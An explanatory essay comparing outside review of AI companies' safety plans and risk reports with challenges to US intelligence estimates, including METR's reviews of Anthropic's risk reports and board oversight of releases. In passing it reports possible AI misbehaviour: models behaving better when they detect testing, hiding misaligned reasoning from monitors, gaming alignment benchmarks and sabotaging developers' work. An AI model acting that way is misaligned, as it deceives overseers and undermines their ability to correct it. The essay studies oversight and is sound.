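# Outside Review of an AI Company's Safety Plan Compared with Review of a Government Intelligence Estimate

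## What are an intelligence estimate, a company safety plan and an outside review?

An intelligence estimate is a written judgment about a foreign actor or event that a government's intelligence agencies prepare for policymakers. The agencies have at times been badly wrong, and since the 1970s the United States, Israel and other countries have asked outsiders or dissenting teams to challenge the agencies' conclusions.

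Companies that develop advanced AI now write safety plans, which have a similar purpose. In a safety plan, a developer describes the dangers its AI may pose and explains why it believes its safety measures are enough. Outside reviewers have begun to test these plans, and the intelligence exercises are an obvious precedent for how to do this.

A few terms apply in both settings. An outside reviewer is a person or body that tests the estimate or plan and does not work for its author. The commissioner is whoever orders the review, receives its findings and has the power to act on them. The mandate is the instruction that sets what the reviewer may examine, for whom and for how long.

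### How the United States makes an estimate

The National Intelligence Estimate, or NIE, is the most formal judgment that the US intelligence agencies issue jointly. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates*, a 2011 briefing for members of Congress, NIEs are forward-looking and cover foreign developments. They do not compare American forces with foreign ones, and they usually omit the details of planned US policy. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *National Intelligence Estimates*, the agencies produced 1,500 NIEs between 1950 and 1973.

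The National Intelligence Council, a body of senior analysts and outside experts, runs the process. Under the U.S. Code's *National Intelligence Council* section, the Director of National Intelligence, who heads the country's intelligence agencies, appoints the Council's members and can remove them at will. The section also requires the Council to include individual agencies' alternative views in its estimates.

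A senior civilian official, a military commander or a leader in Congress can request an NIE, and the Council can also start one itself. The Director authorises the work. Motives can be mixed. *CIA Support to Policymakers* (Treverton, 2013) recounts the history of the 2007 estimate on Iran's nuclear programme. The Council wanted to update its older findings, while members of Congress feared that the Bush administration was preparing for war and wrote a demand for a comprehensive Iran estimate into that year's defence authorisation act. The Council split the task into three estimates to keep it manageable.

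One of the Council's national intelligence officers, each a specialist in a region or subject, then writes the terms of reference, a short paper listing the questions, the drafting assignments and the schedule. The agencies comment on this paper. An analyst, often on loan to the Council and usually from the CIA, writes the first draft. The Council criticises the draft and sends it to the agencies, whose experts read it separately. Representatives of the agencies then meet to go through the text line by line, a stage that officials call coordination. Coordination of the Iran estimate took several rounds, each lasting several days. The CIA's clandestine service also checks the sources for any that it has withdrawn or come to doubt. Finally, the heads of the agencies meet as the National Intelligence Board, chaired by the Director, and approve the text.

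An estimate normally takes months to produce. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons took less than three weeks, and the one on Iran took seventeen months. The Iran draft was ready for the Board in June 2007 when new intelligence came in, and the team went back over its work.

A National Intelligence Estimate states likelihood and confidence separately. Words such as "probably" and "unlikely" express how likely the agencies think something is. The agencies also state high, moderate or low confidence in each judgment, depending mostly on the quality of the information behind it. They can therefore judge an event probable but have low confidence in that judgment.

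Every agency has the right to dissent from all or part of an estimate, either in the text or in a footnote, according to an undated CIA description of the process. In the 2002 Iraq estimate, the State Department's intelligence bureau rejected the majority view that Baghdad was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme, and doubted that Iraq wanted a shipment of aluminium tubes in order to enrich uranium. The Air Force's intelligence director questioned a claim about drones and biological agents. After the invasion turned up no such weapons, the Council began to include disagreements, and the reasons for them, in the key judgments, the summary that most readers see. The 2007 Iran summary recorded that the Energy Department and the Council had only moderate confidence that Iran had halted its whole weapons programme. An estimate that contains dissents is still the Director's document. The Congressional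 Research Service explains that the conclusions of an NIE count as the Director's official position.

The finished estimate goes to the president, senior policymakers and the House and Senate intelligence committees. These readers can ask for an estimate, but they don't take part in drafting or coordinating it. The public seldom sees any of it. When the Director released the key judgments on Iran in December 2007, the opening statement that Tehran had halted its weapons programme seemed to undercut the administration's campaign for sanctions, and Treverton describes officials who felt blindsided by their own intelligence agencies. Within months, both the Director and the Council's chairman were resisting further releases.

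In 2026 the system is under strain. Griffin, in *Estimating the estimators*, reported in August that the Council had moved into the Director's headquarters and that several of its senior staff and the official who oversaw it had left. By November the CIA was reluctant to lend staff to the Council, which relies on borrowed analysts to write many of its drafts, according to Intelligence Online's *Sur fond de tensions avec la CIA, le DNI Jay Clayton peine* (2026).

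An NIE goes through a good deal of review, but nearly all of it is by colleagues. The Congressional Research Service quotes senior intelligence officials who looked back in 2004 at the work on Iraq. They found that the people who draft an NIE are usually the analysts whose earlier papers it draws on, and that little independent knowledge or outside opinion got in. John McLaughlin, then deputy director of central intelligence, complained instead that negotiation between agencies watered the judgments down. Line-by-line coordination is good at exposing disagreements among the agencies, but it does much less to expose an assumption they all share, as they largely did on Iraq.

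### How governments have challenged their own estimates

The most ambitious remedy is to give a rival team the same evidence. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates-A-B Team Episode*, the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel that advises the White House from outside the agencies, did this in 1976. It commissioned three groups of outsiders to examine the data behind the National Intelligence Estimate on Soviet strategic forces. Together they became known as Team B, and the agencies' own analysts as Team A. Team B's report on Soviet objectives, reprinted in the National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025), describes its mandate as taking an independent look at the data to determine whether there was a good case that Soviet aims were more ambitious than the estimate allowed. That question favored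 one answer, and Pulcini notes in *Breaking the ONE* that the team's members were hardliners.

Israel chose a permanent office. After the surprise attack by Egypt and Syria in October 1973, a commission of inquiry found that national leaders had received only one assessment, from military intelligence. According to an opinion article in The Jerusalem Post, one result was a Review Department inside military intelligence to act as devil's advocate. Israelis call it Ipcha Mistabra, an Aramaic phrase that means roughly "the opposite is more likely".

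The same war prompted William Colby, then the US director of central intelligence, to propose a devil's advocate for the American agencies. Marchio's *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after the Arab-Israeli War* shows that the proposal produced neither an office nor a directive at the time. The CIA did create a standing unit of this general kind, the Red Cell, after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Its small group of analysts is told to think differently from the rest of the agency and to write short, provocative papers. Unlike Team B, the Red Cell does not redo an estimate starting from the evidence, and its readers know not to take its papers as the agency's settled view.

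Congress made the practice a legal duty three years later. Section 1017 of the *Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004* gave the Director of National Intelligence 180 days to set up a process for alternative analysis, which the act also calls "red-team analysis". The Director had to make a person or body responsible for ensuring that the agencies, "as appropriate", carry out such analysis of the information and conclusions in their products. The Director also had to report to the two intelligence committees within 270 days.

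Section 1017 does not specify how often an agency must do this, who should do it, or what must happen if the red team disagrees with the product. It also does not require outsiders, so an agency can comply by having its own staff challenge its work. Section 1019 of the same act requires regular reviews of finished intelligence by someone who takes no part in producing it. These reviews examine whether analysts used all available sources and expressed their uncertainty properly. Section 1020 allows analysts who believe that politics has distorted their work to take the matter to a designated official, who may open an inquiry.

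### What a developer's safety plan contains

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known examples. Such a company usually publishes several documents about safety, and a reviewer would test each of them differently.

The safety framework is the company's standing policy. In it, the company lists the severe harms it is worried about, typically help with biological or chemical weapons, large cyberattacks, and AI that escapes human control or greatly speeds up AI research. For each harm, the company describes the level of ability at which the danger would become serious, the tests that should show when a model reaches that level, and the safeguards it intends to have ready by then. Most frameworks also name the people who make the final decision. Examples are OpenAI's Preparedness Framework,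 Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Much of each framework describes what the company will do if a model has certain abilities. The company writes these conditions itself and can change them.

The framework contains little about the models the company is running today. The developer covers those in a risk report, a periodic document in which it states how large it thinks particular risks from its models are, and why. A report on the risk that a model sabotages the company's own work, for example, would describe what the model can do, what misbehaviour staff have seen in testing and in use, and how closely people and software monitor the model while it works. It would end with an overall judgment, perhaps that the risk is very low. A system card, by contrast, accompanies the release of a single model and consists largely of test results.

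A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The author starts with one top claim and breaks it down into smaller claims until each rests on something another person can check. The practice comes from older industries. In Britain, for instance, operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have to write safety cases.

Suppose a developer claims that releasing a certain model will not give a novice serious help in making a dangerous pathogen. It could cite test results to argue that the model lacks the necessary knowledge, but this argument depends on the testers having drawn out everything the model can do. Or it could concede that the model has the knowledge and argue that filters will block the relevant answers. It would then need evidence that determined users cannot get round the filters. If the danger comes from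 the model's own conduct, the developer might argue that controls would stop any harmful action in time, or that the model has no tendency to attempt one. Laying out the argument this way helps a reviewer see which claims the conclusion depends on. If a necessary claim fails, the argument no longer supports the conclusion, however good the rest of it is.

In practice the documents overlap. A framework may call for a safety case before a release, and a risk report may contain a less formal argument that is close to a safety case.

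### Who reviews the plans

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has one of the longest public records. Its list of evaluation reports runs from GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023 to Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. Twelve of the fifteen entries were partnerships with the developer. The other three had no company involvement and covered the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, whose weights anyone can download. METR accepts no payment for this work, but it does accept model access and free usage from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. An evaluator that wants to test an unreleased model has little choice but to accept the access.

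METR both tests AI models and reviews companies' reasoning about them. Its published reviews of developers' own risk assessments are closer to what Team B did than model testing is, because they examine somebody else's judgment. METR also carried out two risk assessment exercises in 2026, one in February and March and the other from August to October. It recommends that such an assessment look at the incidents a developer has recorded internally, and at whether training may have suppressed signs of worse misalignment. An assessor should also ask whether AI agents inside the company could do serious harm without anyone catching them, and how much automation is speeding up the company's own progress.

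Apollo Research, based in London, focuses on scheming, in which a model pursues its own aims while hiding them from the people in charge of it. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory in San Francisco, builds tools for studying how models behave and what goes on inside them. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tests frontier models for dangers such as cyberattack and biological misuse. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, does related work. The private reviewers work on terms they agree with each company.

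Most of this still falls short of what some researchers call an audit. The proposal *Frontier AI Auditing* reserves the term for rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, together with an evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. The definition also requires deep, secure access to non-public information. Such an audit would extend to models that a company uses only internally, its information security and how it makes safety decisions. The proposal distinguishes four levels of assurance, with higher levels giving more confidence in the findings. It recommends the lowest as a baseline for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

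### Four supposed differences

An intelligence agency and an AI developer each hold information that outsiders lack and issue judgments on which other people's safety may depend. This similarity suggests that a method governments have used on the agencies might also work on the companies, but four differences between them are said to be obstacles.

One difference is that a president, or a director acting for the president, has authority over both the analysts who write an estimate and the team that challenges it, and can order the two to cooperate and then act on the result. Nobody appears to have that authority over both an AI company and its reviewer. Another difference is that a company can dismiss a reviewer it invited in, while an agency presumably cannot dismiss a rival team that its superiors imposed on it.

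The third supposed difference is in secrecy and deadlines. A developer has trade secrets to protect and competitors to beat, so it has reasons to limit both what a reviewer sees and how long the reviewer has before a model's release. A government team with security clearances might seem able to read everything and take its time, although the agencies finished the 2002 Iraq estimate itself in a few weeks.

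The last is legal standing, meaning the powers and protections that law gives a reviewer, such as entry to premises, access to records and a right to a response. An outside reviewer of an AI company's plan has none of these unless a regulator or a statute grants them. Section 1017 does not give a government red team the right to see any files or receive an answer either.

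## Does a safety plan make the same kind of claim as an estimate?

Those four differences all concern the reviewer's position. The documents may also differ, and if they do, even a reviewer with full security clearances and a president's backing would have a different job at an AI company.

In an intelligence estimate, analysts judge somebody else's conduct. The analysts who wrote the 2007 estimate on Iran had no part in Iran's nuclear programme, could neither stop nor restart it, and left the response to the president and Congress. By contrast, a developer writing a safety plan describes a model it built. It also makes statements about its own future conduct, and often includes its decision that the remaining risk is acceptable.

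Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, contains this mixture. Its argument about misalignment (a model having aims that its developer did not intend) rests on eight numbered claims. Several are judgments about the models. The company thinks they are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (roughly, the ability to do harmful things without anyone noticing), and very unlikely to have a severe misalignment that affects all their behaviour and that its staff have missed. Other claims depend on what Anthropic's own people and systems do. The company judges that catastrophic harm from the misalignment it knows about is "likely to be mitigated", and it describes the measures it relies on, including software that monitors how staff use the models, sealed-off computing environments and reviews of code changes. Another claim is that the company has thought of enough ways for things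 to go wrong.

The terms "unlikely" and "very unlikely" would be familiar to anyone who has drafted a National Intelligence Estimate, but "likely to be mitigated" is partly a promise. It holds only while staff keep the monitors running, read the alerts and act on them. A reviewer may find in October that a monitor works, but the company may no longer be using it in March. Reviewers of an estimate need only ask whether the analysts read the evidence properly, whereas somebody reviewing a plan must also ask whether the company will keep its word, and check later whether it did.

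Because an AI company controls what its safety plan describes, a review has the advantage that it can lead to changes in the facts themselves. Critics who find a gap in an estimate of Iran's programme can improve only the estimate. When METR reviewed Anthropic's first report of this kind in October 2025, it recommended that the company track incidents, run additional tests and filter its training data, any of which could lower the risk itself. Reviewing a safety plan is therefore partly a safety inspection, a task Team B did not have.

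A safety plan that deals with misalignment is in one respect closer to an intelligence estimate than to an ordinary engineering document, because its subject may hide things from the people who study it, as foreign governments do. A bridge is equally strong whether or not an inspector is present, but an AI model may behave better when it detects that someone is testing it. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, and Anthropic lists among the limitations of its August report that it may be more prevalent than the company believes. A reviewer can therefore borrow the intelligence analyst's habit of asking what the evidence would look like if the subject were concealing something.

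### Who gains from the answer

A developer makes money if it concludes its model is safe enough to release. It also creates most of the evidence for that conclusion, since it trains the model, designs many of the tests, surveys its own staff and chooses which results to include. An intelligence agency has no product to sell, and it doesn't create the missile sites and centrifuges it studies.

The agencies are less disinterested than this suggests. Their budgets are easier to defend when the threat is large, their reputations suffer when they miss something, and their political masters may badly want a particular answer. But these pressures can push either way. An agency that has just failed to foresee an attack has a reason to exaggerate the next danger, while one that has just raised a false alarm has a reason to play it down. A government preparing for war would want a different estimate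 of the same adversary than a government hoping for a treaty. Agencies also sometimes resist these pressures, as the 2007 Iran estimate and the State Department's dissent on Iraq show. A reviewer who knows only that an intelligence agency wrote the document therefore can't tell in which direction it is likely to be wrong.

A company's incentives are also somewhat mixed. To impress customers or investors, it might exaggerate what its model can do, and a disaster would badly hurt the company. But if it finds a particular model too dangerous to release, it gives up the revenue, at least for a while. The reviewer of a safety plan therefore has a better idea of where to look for mistakes than the reviewer of an estimate does. They are more likely to be in the reassuring steps, such as an assumption that the tests would have caught a problem.

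The case for telling a reviewer to look mainly for underestimated danger is therefore stronger for a safety plan than for an intelligence estimate. Team B's instructions favoured the more threatening view of Soviet aims, which was a serious flaw because the estimate might have been wrong in either direction. But a safety plan's reviewer with that mandate will nearly always find some underestimated danger, so the commissioner will still need someone to judge how much it matters.

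AI companies and intelligence agencies also differ more in degree than in kind in their control over evidence. Intelligence agencies choose what to collect and whom to believe. But the United States has several of them, some with their own sources and all with the right to dissent in the text. No rival bureau inside an AI company has a comparable right, and outsiders can't test an unreleased model without the developer's permission. How much outside reviewers see depends on the engagement. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based solely on the company's internal version of the August document, under terms that let Anthropic veto publication. Reviewers in that position can check whether an argument is coherent, but they largely have to trust the company about the underlying facts.

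### A release decision in numbers

The author's stake in the answer causes problems even when the evidence is complete and everyone reads it honestly. The figures in the following example are invented.

Suppose a firm will earn $2 billion by releasing a model, whether or not anything goes wrong afterwards. The release has probability *p* of causing a catastrophe that costs $500 billion. The firm would bear $50 billion of this, because most of the harm would fall on people outside it and a company cannot lose more than it is worth. Release pays on average if *p* times the loss is smaller than the gain, so the break-even probability is the gain divided by the loss. This is 2/50, or 4%, for the firm and 2/500, or 0.4%, for society as a whole.

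| | The firm | Society |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from release | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| Loss in a catastrophe | $50 billion | $500 billion |
| Break-even probability | 4% | 0.4% |
| Average result if *p* is 1% | gain of $1.5 billion | loss of $3 billion |

Suppose that the firm and an outside reviewer both put the probability at 1%. The firm should release the model if it considers only its own interest, but the reviewer, who counts everyone's losses, should object. They would be in the same dispute if they agreed on any other probability between 0.4% and 4%. More testing would not resolve it, because they don't disagree about the facts.

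A defender of the firm could fairly object that the table leaves out the benefit to users. If the model is worth another $3 billion to the people who use it, society's total gain is $5 billion and its break-even probability rises to 1%, the figure on which both sides agreed. The answer also depends on what would happen without the release. If a competitor is about to put out a similar model that carries a 0.7% chance of the same catastrophe, the firm might argue that its release raises the total from 0.7% to 1%. That increase of 0.3 percentage points is below society's original break-even of 0.4%. But every developer in the race could reason this way, and then all of them would release. The choice between total and added risk also arises in actual plans. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi praised Anthropic for assessing both in August.

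A reviewer of a safety plan must therefore test the decision rule as well as the probability. The reviewer needs to know whose losses the company counted, which benefits it set against them, whether it used total or added risk, and what probability would have made it hold the model back. Unless the plan includes that threshold, the reviewer can't tell whether the company applied a rule at all.

Describing risks in words makes this harder. In ordinary speech, 0.3% and 3% are both "very low", but in the original example they fall on opposite sides of society's break-even point. A reviewer who agrees that a risk is very low may not have agreed that it is below that point.

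Government has the same problem, since officials who act on an estimate do not personally suffer the harm of a mistaken war. But the analysts who write the estimate do not choose the policy, so a team that challenges their work can leave the president and Congress to weigh the possible harms. A company writing a safety plan both estimates the possible harms and weighs them.

### What METR found in Anthropic's reports

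METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports give some idea of what an outsider finds in such a document. In four reviews between October 2025 and November 2026, METR agreed with the company's overall judgment that the risk was low or very low, but objected to parts of the reasoning behind it. In the latest review, METR also objected to the company's position on a threshold the company had set itself.

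In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) released a report for Anthropic as practice for duties that the company's Responsible Scaling Policy might impose later. They concluded that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low, but not fully negligible, sabotage risk, the company's term for the risk of models acting on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) endorses the conclusion that the risk was low. METR had seen an unredacted draft, asked follow-up questions and received further non-public evidence, and both documents were revised several times during the review.

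METR's main reservation was that Opus 4 might do some reasoning that it did not write down. Models like it write out their reasoning before they act, which gives the developer something to inspect. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 could not hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that Anthropic had not been precise about which tasks it meant, and that the claim did not cover simple reasoning about a bad goal or about whether a situation was a test. In theory, Opus 4 could be doing a good deal of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning without the evaluations making this obvious. METR thought this unlikely, partly because of experience with earlier models and partly because Opus 4's abilities were limited, a reason that will stop applying as models improve.

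A related doubt came up again in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which examined the company's report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. The reviewers again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. They mainly disagreed with Anthropic about how reliably its alignment assessment would detect bad behaviour. The model might have behaved well because it recognised the tests. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, which gave the reviewers the impression that there could be more. They considered several of the supporting claims weak without further analysis and experiments.

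They added that they would have been less confident in the conclusion if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident or a dramatic new display of ability. A few quiet weeks are very weak evidence against a rare catastrophe. If the chance of one were 10% a year, spread evenly, a month would still pass without a catastrophe more than 99 times in 100. The same weeks are better evidence about what a model can do, because many people were trying it and a startling new ability would probably have come to light.

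METR gave its harshest verdict in May 2026, in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. It judged that Anthropic had not adequately supported the claim, made in its February risk report, that Opus 4.6 or any less capable Anthropic model posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research and development in any field.

Many of the problems were in a survey of how people used the model. METR thought the sample was too small and the answer options too coarse. It also criticised the framing and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. In summarising the results, Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. The error was small, but it favoured the company's conclusion and mattered more because the sample was small. METR also found that Anthropic had concentrated on whether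 AI could take over research entirely and had overlooked the possibility that it might greatly speed up research long before that.

METR still accepted the conclusion. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had only the evidence in the original report. But since the model's release, METR's own evaluations had indicated that Opus 4.6 could not automate research in important fields, and nobody had publicly reported it doing so.

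In both March and May, the reviewers drew part of their confidence from evidence that did not exist when the company decided to release the model. A reviewer who had to finish before the release would have had only the company's argument, which METR found inadequate in May. The problem is worse for models that a company uses internally and never sells, because the public has no chance to discover what they can do. Anthropic's August report covers some unreleased models.

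An intelligence reviewer would find the May result familiar. An estimate can be right for bad reasons, and a team that checks only the conclusion will miss this. Flawed reasoning matters more in a safety plan, because the company is likely to use the same kind of argument again for its next, more capable model.

### A factor of two

Most statements in a safety plan are hard to prove wrong. In September, Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies do not make structured, standardised claims that an outsider can cleanly verify or falsify. Cotra also argued that when a model does well on an alignment benchmark, it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught it to game the test. Anthropic's eight numbered claims are partly structured, but the company still gives no measure for "low" or "sufficient".

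The company's threshold for AI research acceleration is an exception because it contains a number. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises it from the version of the Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in July 2026. For the threshold to be met, Anthropic must observe or expect its models' overall capabilities to be improving twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that the change comes from AI automation and not, for example, from more computing power.

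By the summer the company was near this line. Anthropic reported in August that Claude was writing a large majority of the new code in its production software, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). In the public version of its risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the public version left out that the company's central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, which read the private version, used its numbers to calculate that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

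That is 1.5% below the threshold. No known method can measure the speed of research nearly that precisely. Brinsa reports that the main benchmark estimate in METR's separate assessment of acceleration at Anthropic had a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Anthropic can defend the public sentence as true, because its best estimate was below two and it believed that any error was probably on the high side. But a reader of "not yet by a factor of 2" could as easily have imagined 1.3 as 1.97, and could not have known that the company considered it plausible that it had passed two. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". This is hard to dispute, because a warning threshold is meant to prompt action before anyone is certain, so readers needed to know that the company might already have crossed it.

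In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold by then.

This resembles the invented release decision, in which two parties agree about the danger but disagree about what it should trigger. The match isn't exact, because METR and Anthropic may also have read some of the measurements differently. But even if both accepted 1.97 as the best estimate, they would still have to agree on how sure a company must be before it treats a threshold as crossed. Given the same data, someone who acts once a crossing is plausible would treat the threshold as crossed, while someone who waits until the best estimate passes two would not.

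By early November the argument had turned to whether Anthropic had already crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its assessment and wrote in a personal capacity, concluded from the published findings that it had. Anthropic had told prospective investors, in its filing to go public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. But as Cotra summarises the policy, the threshold covers a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it has observed, and a company that thinks it may imminently reach a doubling is close to expecting one.

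## Who can order a review and act on its findings?

When METR and Anthropic disagreed in November about whether the company had crossed its own threshold, no one had the authority to settle the matter, so METR published its view and Anthropic kept its own. A president can in principle make intelligence agencies open their files to a rival team, order that team to write its own analysis, and then act on whichever answer seems better. Team B is the usual example, but Gerald Ford used less of this authority than one might expect.

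### How Team B got permission

The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board could recommend but not order a rival analysis. Its members thought the estimates understated the progress of Soviet strategic weapons. On 8 August 1975 the board's chairman, George W. Anderson Jr., handed Ford a letter at a White House meeting, according to the Office of the Historian's *Intelligence and the Experiment in Competitive Analysis*. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence later reported that Anderson wanted the president to authorise the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates foreign and defence policy, to carry out a "competitive analysis".

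The Council's staff drafted a directive, described in the CIA's *Possible Revisions in the NIE Process*, under which a committee of under secretaries would have compared independently prepared estimates with the agencies' own. The White House first asked Colby, who was still director of central intelligence, for comments. Colby had wanted a devil's advocate himself after the 1973 war, and he did not flatly refuse this one. Speaking for the heads of all the intelligence agencies, he proposed in November that the board examine the estimate then under way before deciding what to do. Senator Gary Hart, in separate views attached to the Senate committee's report, described this as halting the board's first attempt, which was true for that year's estimate.

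The board took up Colby's suggestion, found weaknesses in the estimate and asked again in April 1976. By then George H. W. Bush had replaced Colby, and the board now recommended placing the exercise under the director's jurisdiction. Bush agreed, and one of his senior officials, George Carver, drafted the letter in which the board would set out the ground rules. On 26 May Carver asked for permission to send over the letter, which he called a treaty, and Bush approved by writing "[L]et her fly!! OK" on the note.

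*Letter From the Chairman of the President’s Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (Cherne)* set generous terms for the outsiders. Each rival team would see all the information that the government's analysts had on its subject. The two sides would exchange drafts, defend them face to face and write comments on each other's work, without trying to reach a compromise. The director would still issue the estimate as usual, but the outsiders' papers would go with it to selected readers, including the president's national security assistant. The assistant would then choose a panel of senior officials to criticise the experiment.

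A National Intelligence Estimate was the director's document, so in both years the White House let the director answer the request for a review. This is closer to an AI company inviting in a reviewer than the phrase "chain of command" suggests. Approval took more than nine months, and Bush's representatives then arranged and monitored the exercise. But Bush worked for a president who had received the request in person and whose staff had already drafted an order. If the chief executive of an AI company turns a reviewer away, there may be nobody who can overrule the refusal.

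The president and his officials could also act on what they read, although Cherne's letter did not oblige them to. The Senate committee rejected a press report that Team B had completely reversed the estimate. A president can abolish the body that asked for the review, as Jimmy Carter did with the board.

### Who decides on a release

At an AI company, the people who write the safety plan usually work for the person who decides on release. *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that at OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, and then the chief executive, Sam Altman, or a designee decides whether the model is safe enough. Anthropic's arrangement is less clear. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen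 any explicit requirement in the company's prospectus to defer to the board on such a question.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) concedes that the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to govern all the relevant developers and decide whose safety arguments are adequate. For now, a reviewer who wants findings to reach someone more powerful than the plan's author has to look among the bodies that the companies themselves have set up.

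### The board of directors

The AI company's board is the obvious body to order a review and act on its findings. Directors appoint and dismiss the chief executive and can demand internal documents. They could commission an outside review, read it in full and tell management to hold a model back.

Their legal duties allow this. Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm are both public benefit corporations, companies whose directors must pursue a stated public purpose as well as returns for shareholders. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed to sell shares to the public, the company must balance the financial interests of stockholders, the interests of people materially affected by its conduct, and the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Directors with this duty can give up revenue for safety. But the duty doesn't specify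 how much, and directors who approved a risky release could also argue that they had balanced all three.

OpenAI's directors found that their power over the chief executive was limited in practice. On 17 November 2023 they dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Staff revolted and investors applied pressure. Four days later Altman was back, and most of the directors who had removed him left.

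An independent inquiry found that Altman's dismissal was caused by a breakdown of trust, not concern about AI safety, so it should not be counted as a safety review that ended in a halt. A critic quoted by Fortune (2026) believes that the directors did doubt Altman on safety, and that acting on this doubt drove out the people who shared it. Whichever account is right, the board had an undisputed legal right to dismiss its chief executive but could not make the dismissal last a week. Any board thinking of stopping a valuable release has to consider whether staff and investors would accept the decision.

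A board's composition also matters. In October 2026, shortly before Anthropic's listing, *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous blogger loops (2026), described a board of seven seats, one of them vacant. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the president, Daniela Amodei, held two. The chief executive had the deciding vote in a tie, so if the six directors had split evenly over a release, the decision would have gone back to the executive whose plan they were judging.

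### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board has a safety committee whose powers have grown. When OpenAI (2024) formed it, the committee could only make recommendations to the full board, and Altman was a member. That September, OpenAI turned it into an independent oversight committee that no longer included Altman and was led by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. Management would brief the committee on the safety evaluations of major models, and the committee, along with the full board, would have authority to delay a release.

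In October 2025 OpenAI reorganised its business under the control of a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, which appoints every director of the commercial company. As part of the settlement, OpenAI signed a memorandum with California's attorney general. According to Stokel-Walker, the memorandum explicitly authorises the committee to require changes in safety procedures and to halt a release even if it meets the company's own safety thresholds. The committee can therefore act without proving that management broke a rule, which matters when reviewer and company agree on the size of a risk but not on whether it is acceptable.

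Kolter described the job more modestly to O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel may have one of the most*. He said the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had, and that it could "request delays" until the company put certain safeguards in place. Asked whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, he declined to answer because its proceedings are confidential. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether it has stopped any dangerous models or approved everything it reviewed.

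The committee is also not fully separate from the business. Kolter sits only on the foundation's board, but he can attend the commercial board's meetings and see its information on safety decisions. When O'Brien wrote, the committee's other three members were also directors of the commercial company. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that with so many people on both boards, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

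The committee now has direct contact with outside reviewers. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (November 2026) describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests that was due to start in early December. The committee will receive Transluce's complete findings, including whatever OpenAI removes from the public version. The reviewers can also take disputes about access or redactions to the committee, if necessary without going through management.

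Of these arrangements, this one comes closest to Team B's route to the White House, because the full findings go to a body that can stop the release. But Transluce made its agreement with OpenAI, and nothing in the announcement indicates that the committee ordered the review or has to rule on disputes. Kolter's committee seems to be in a strong position to act on reviews, but it is not yet publicly known whether it also chooses the questions and demands the files.

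### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic's outside check is a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company, and they elect and can remove four of the seven directors. In April 2026, Anthropic changed its safety policy to let the trust request outside review of the company's risk reports and approve the choice of reviewers, and to require management to brief the trust regularly. In its summary of the change, the company does not say whether the trustees receive a reviewer's report unredacted.

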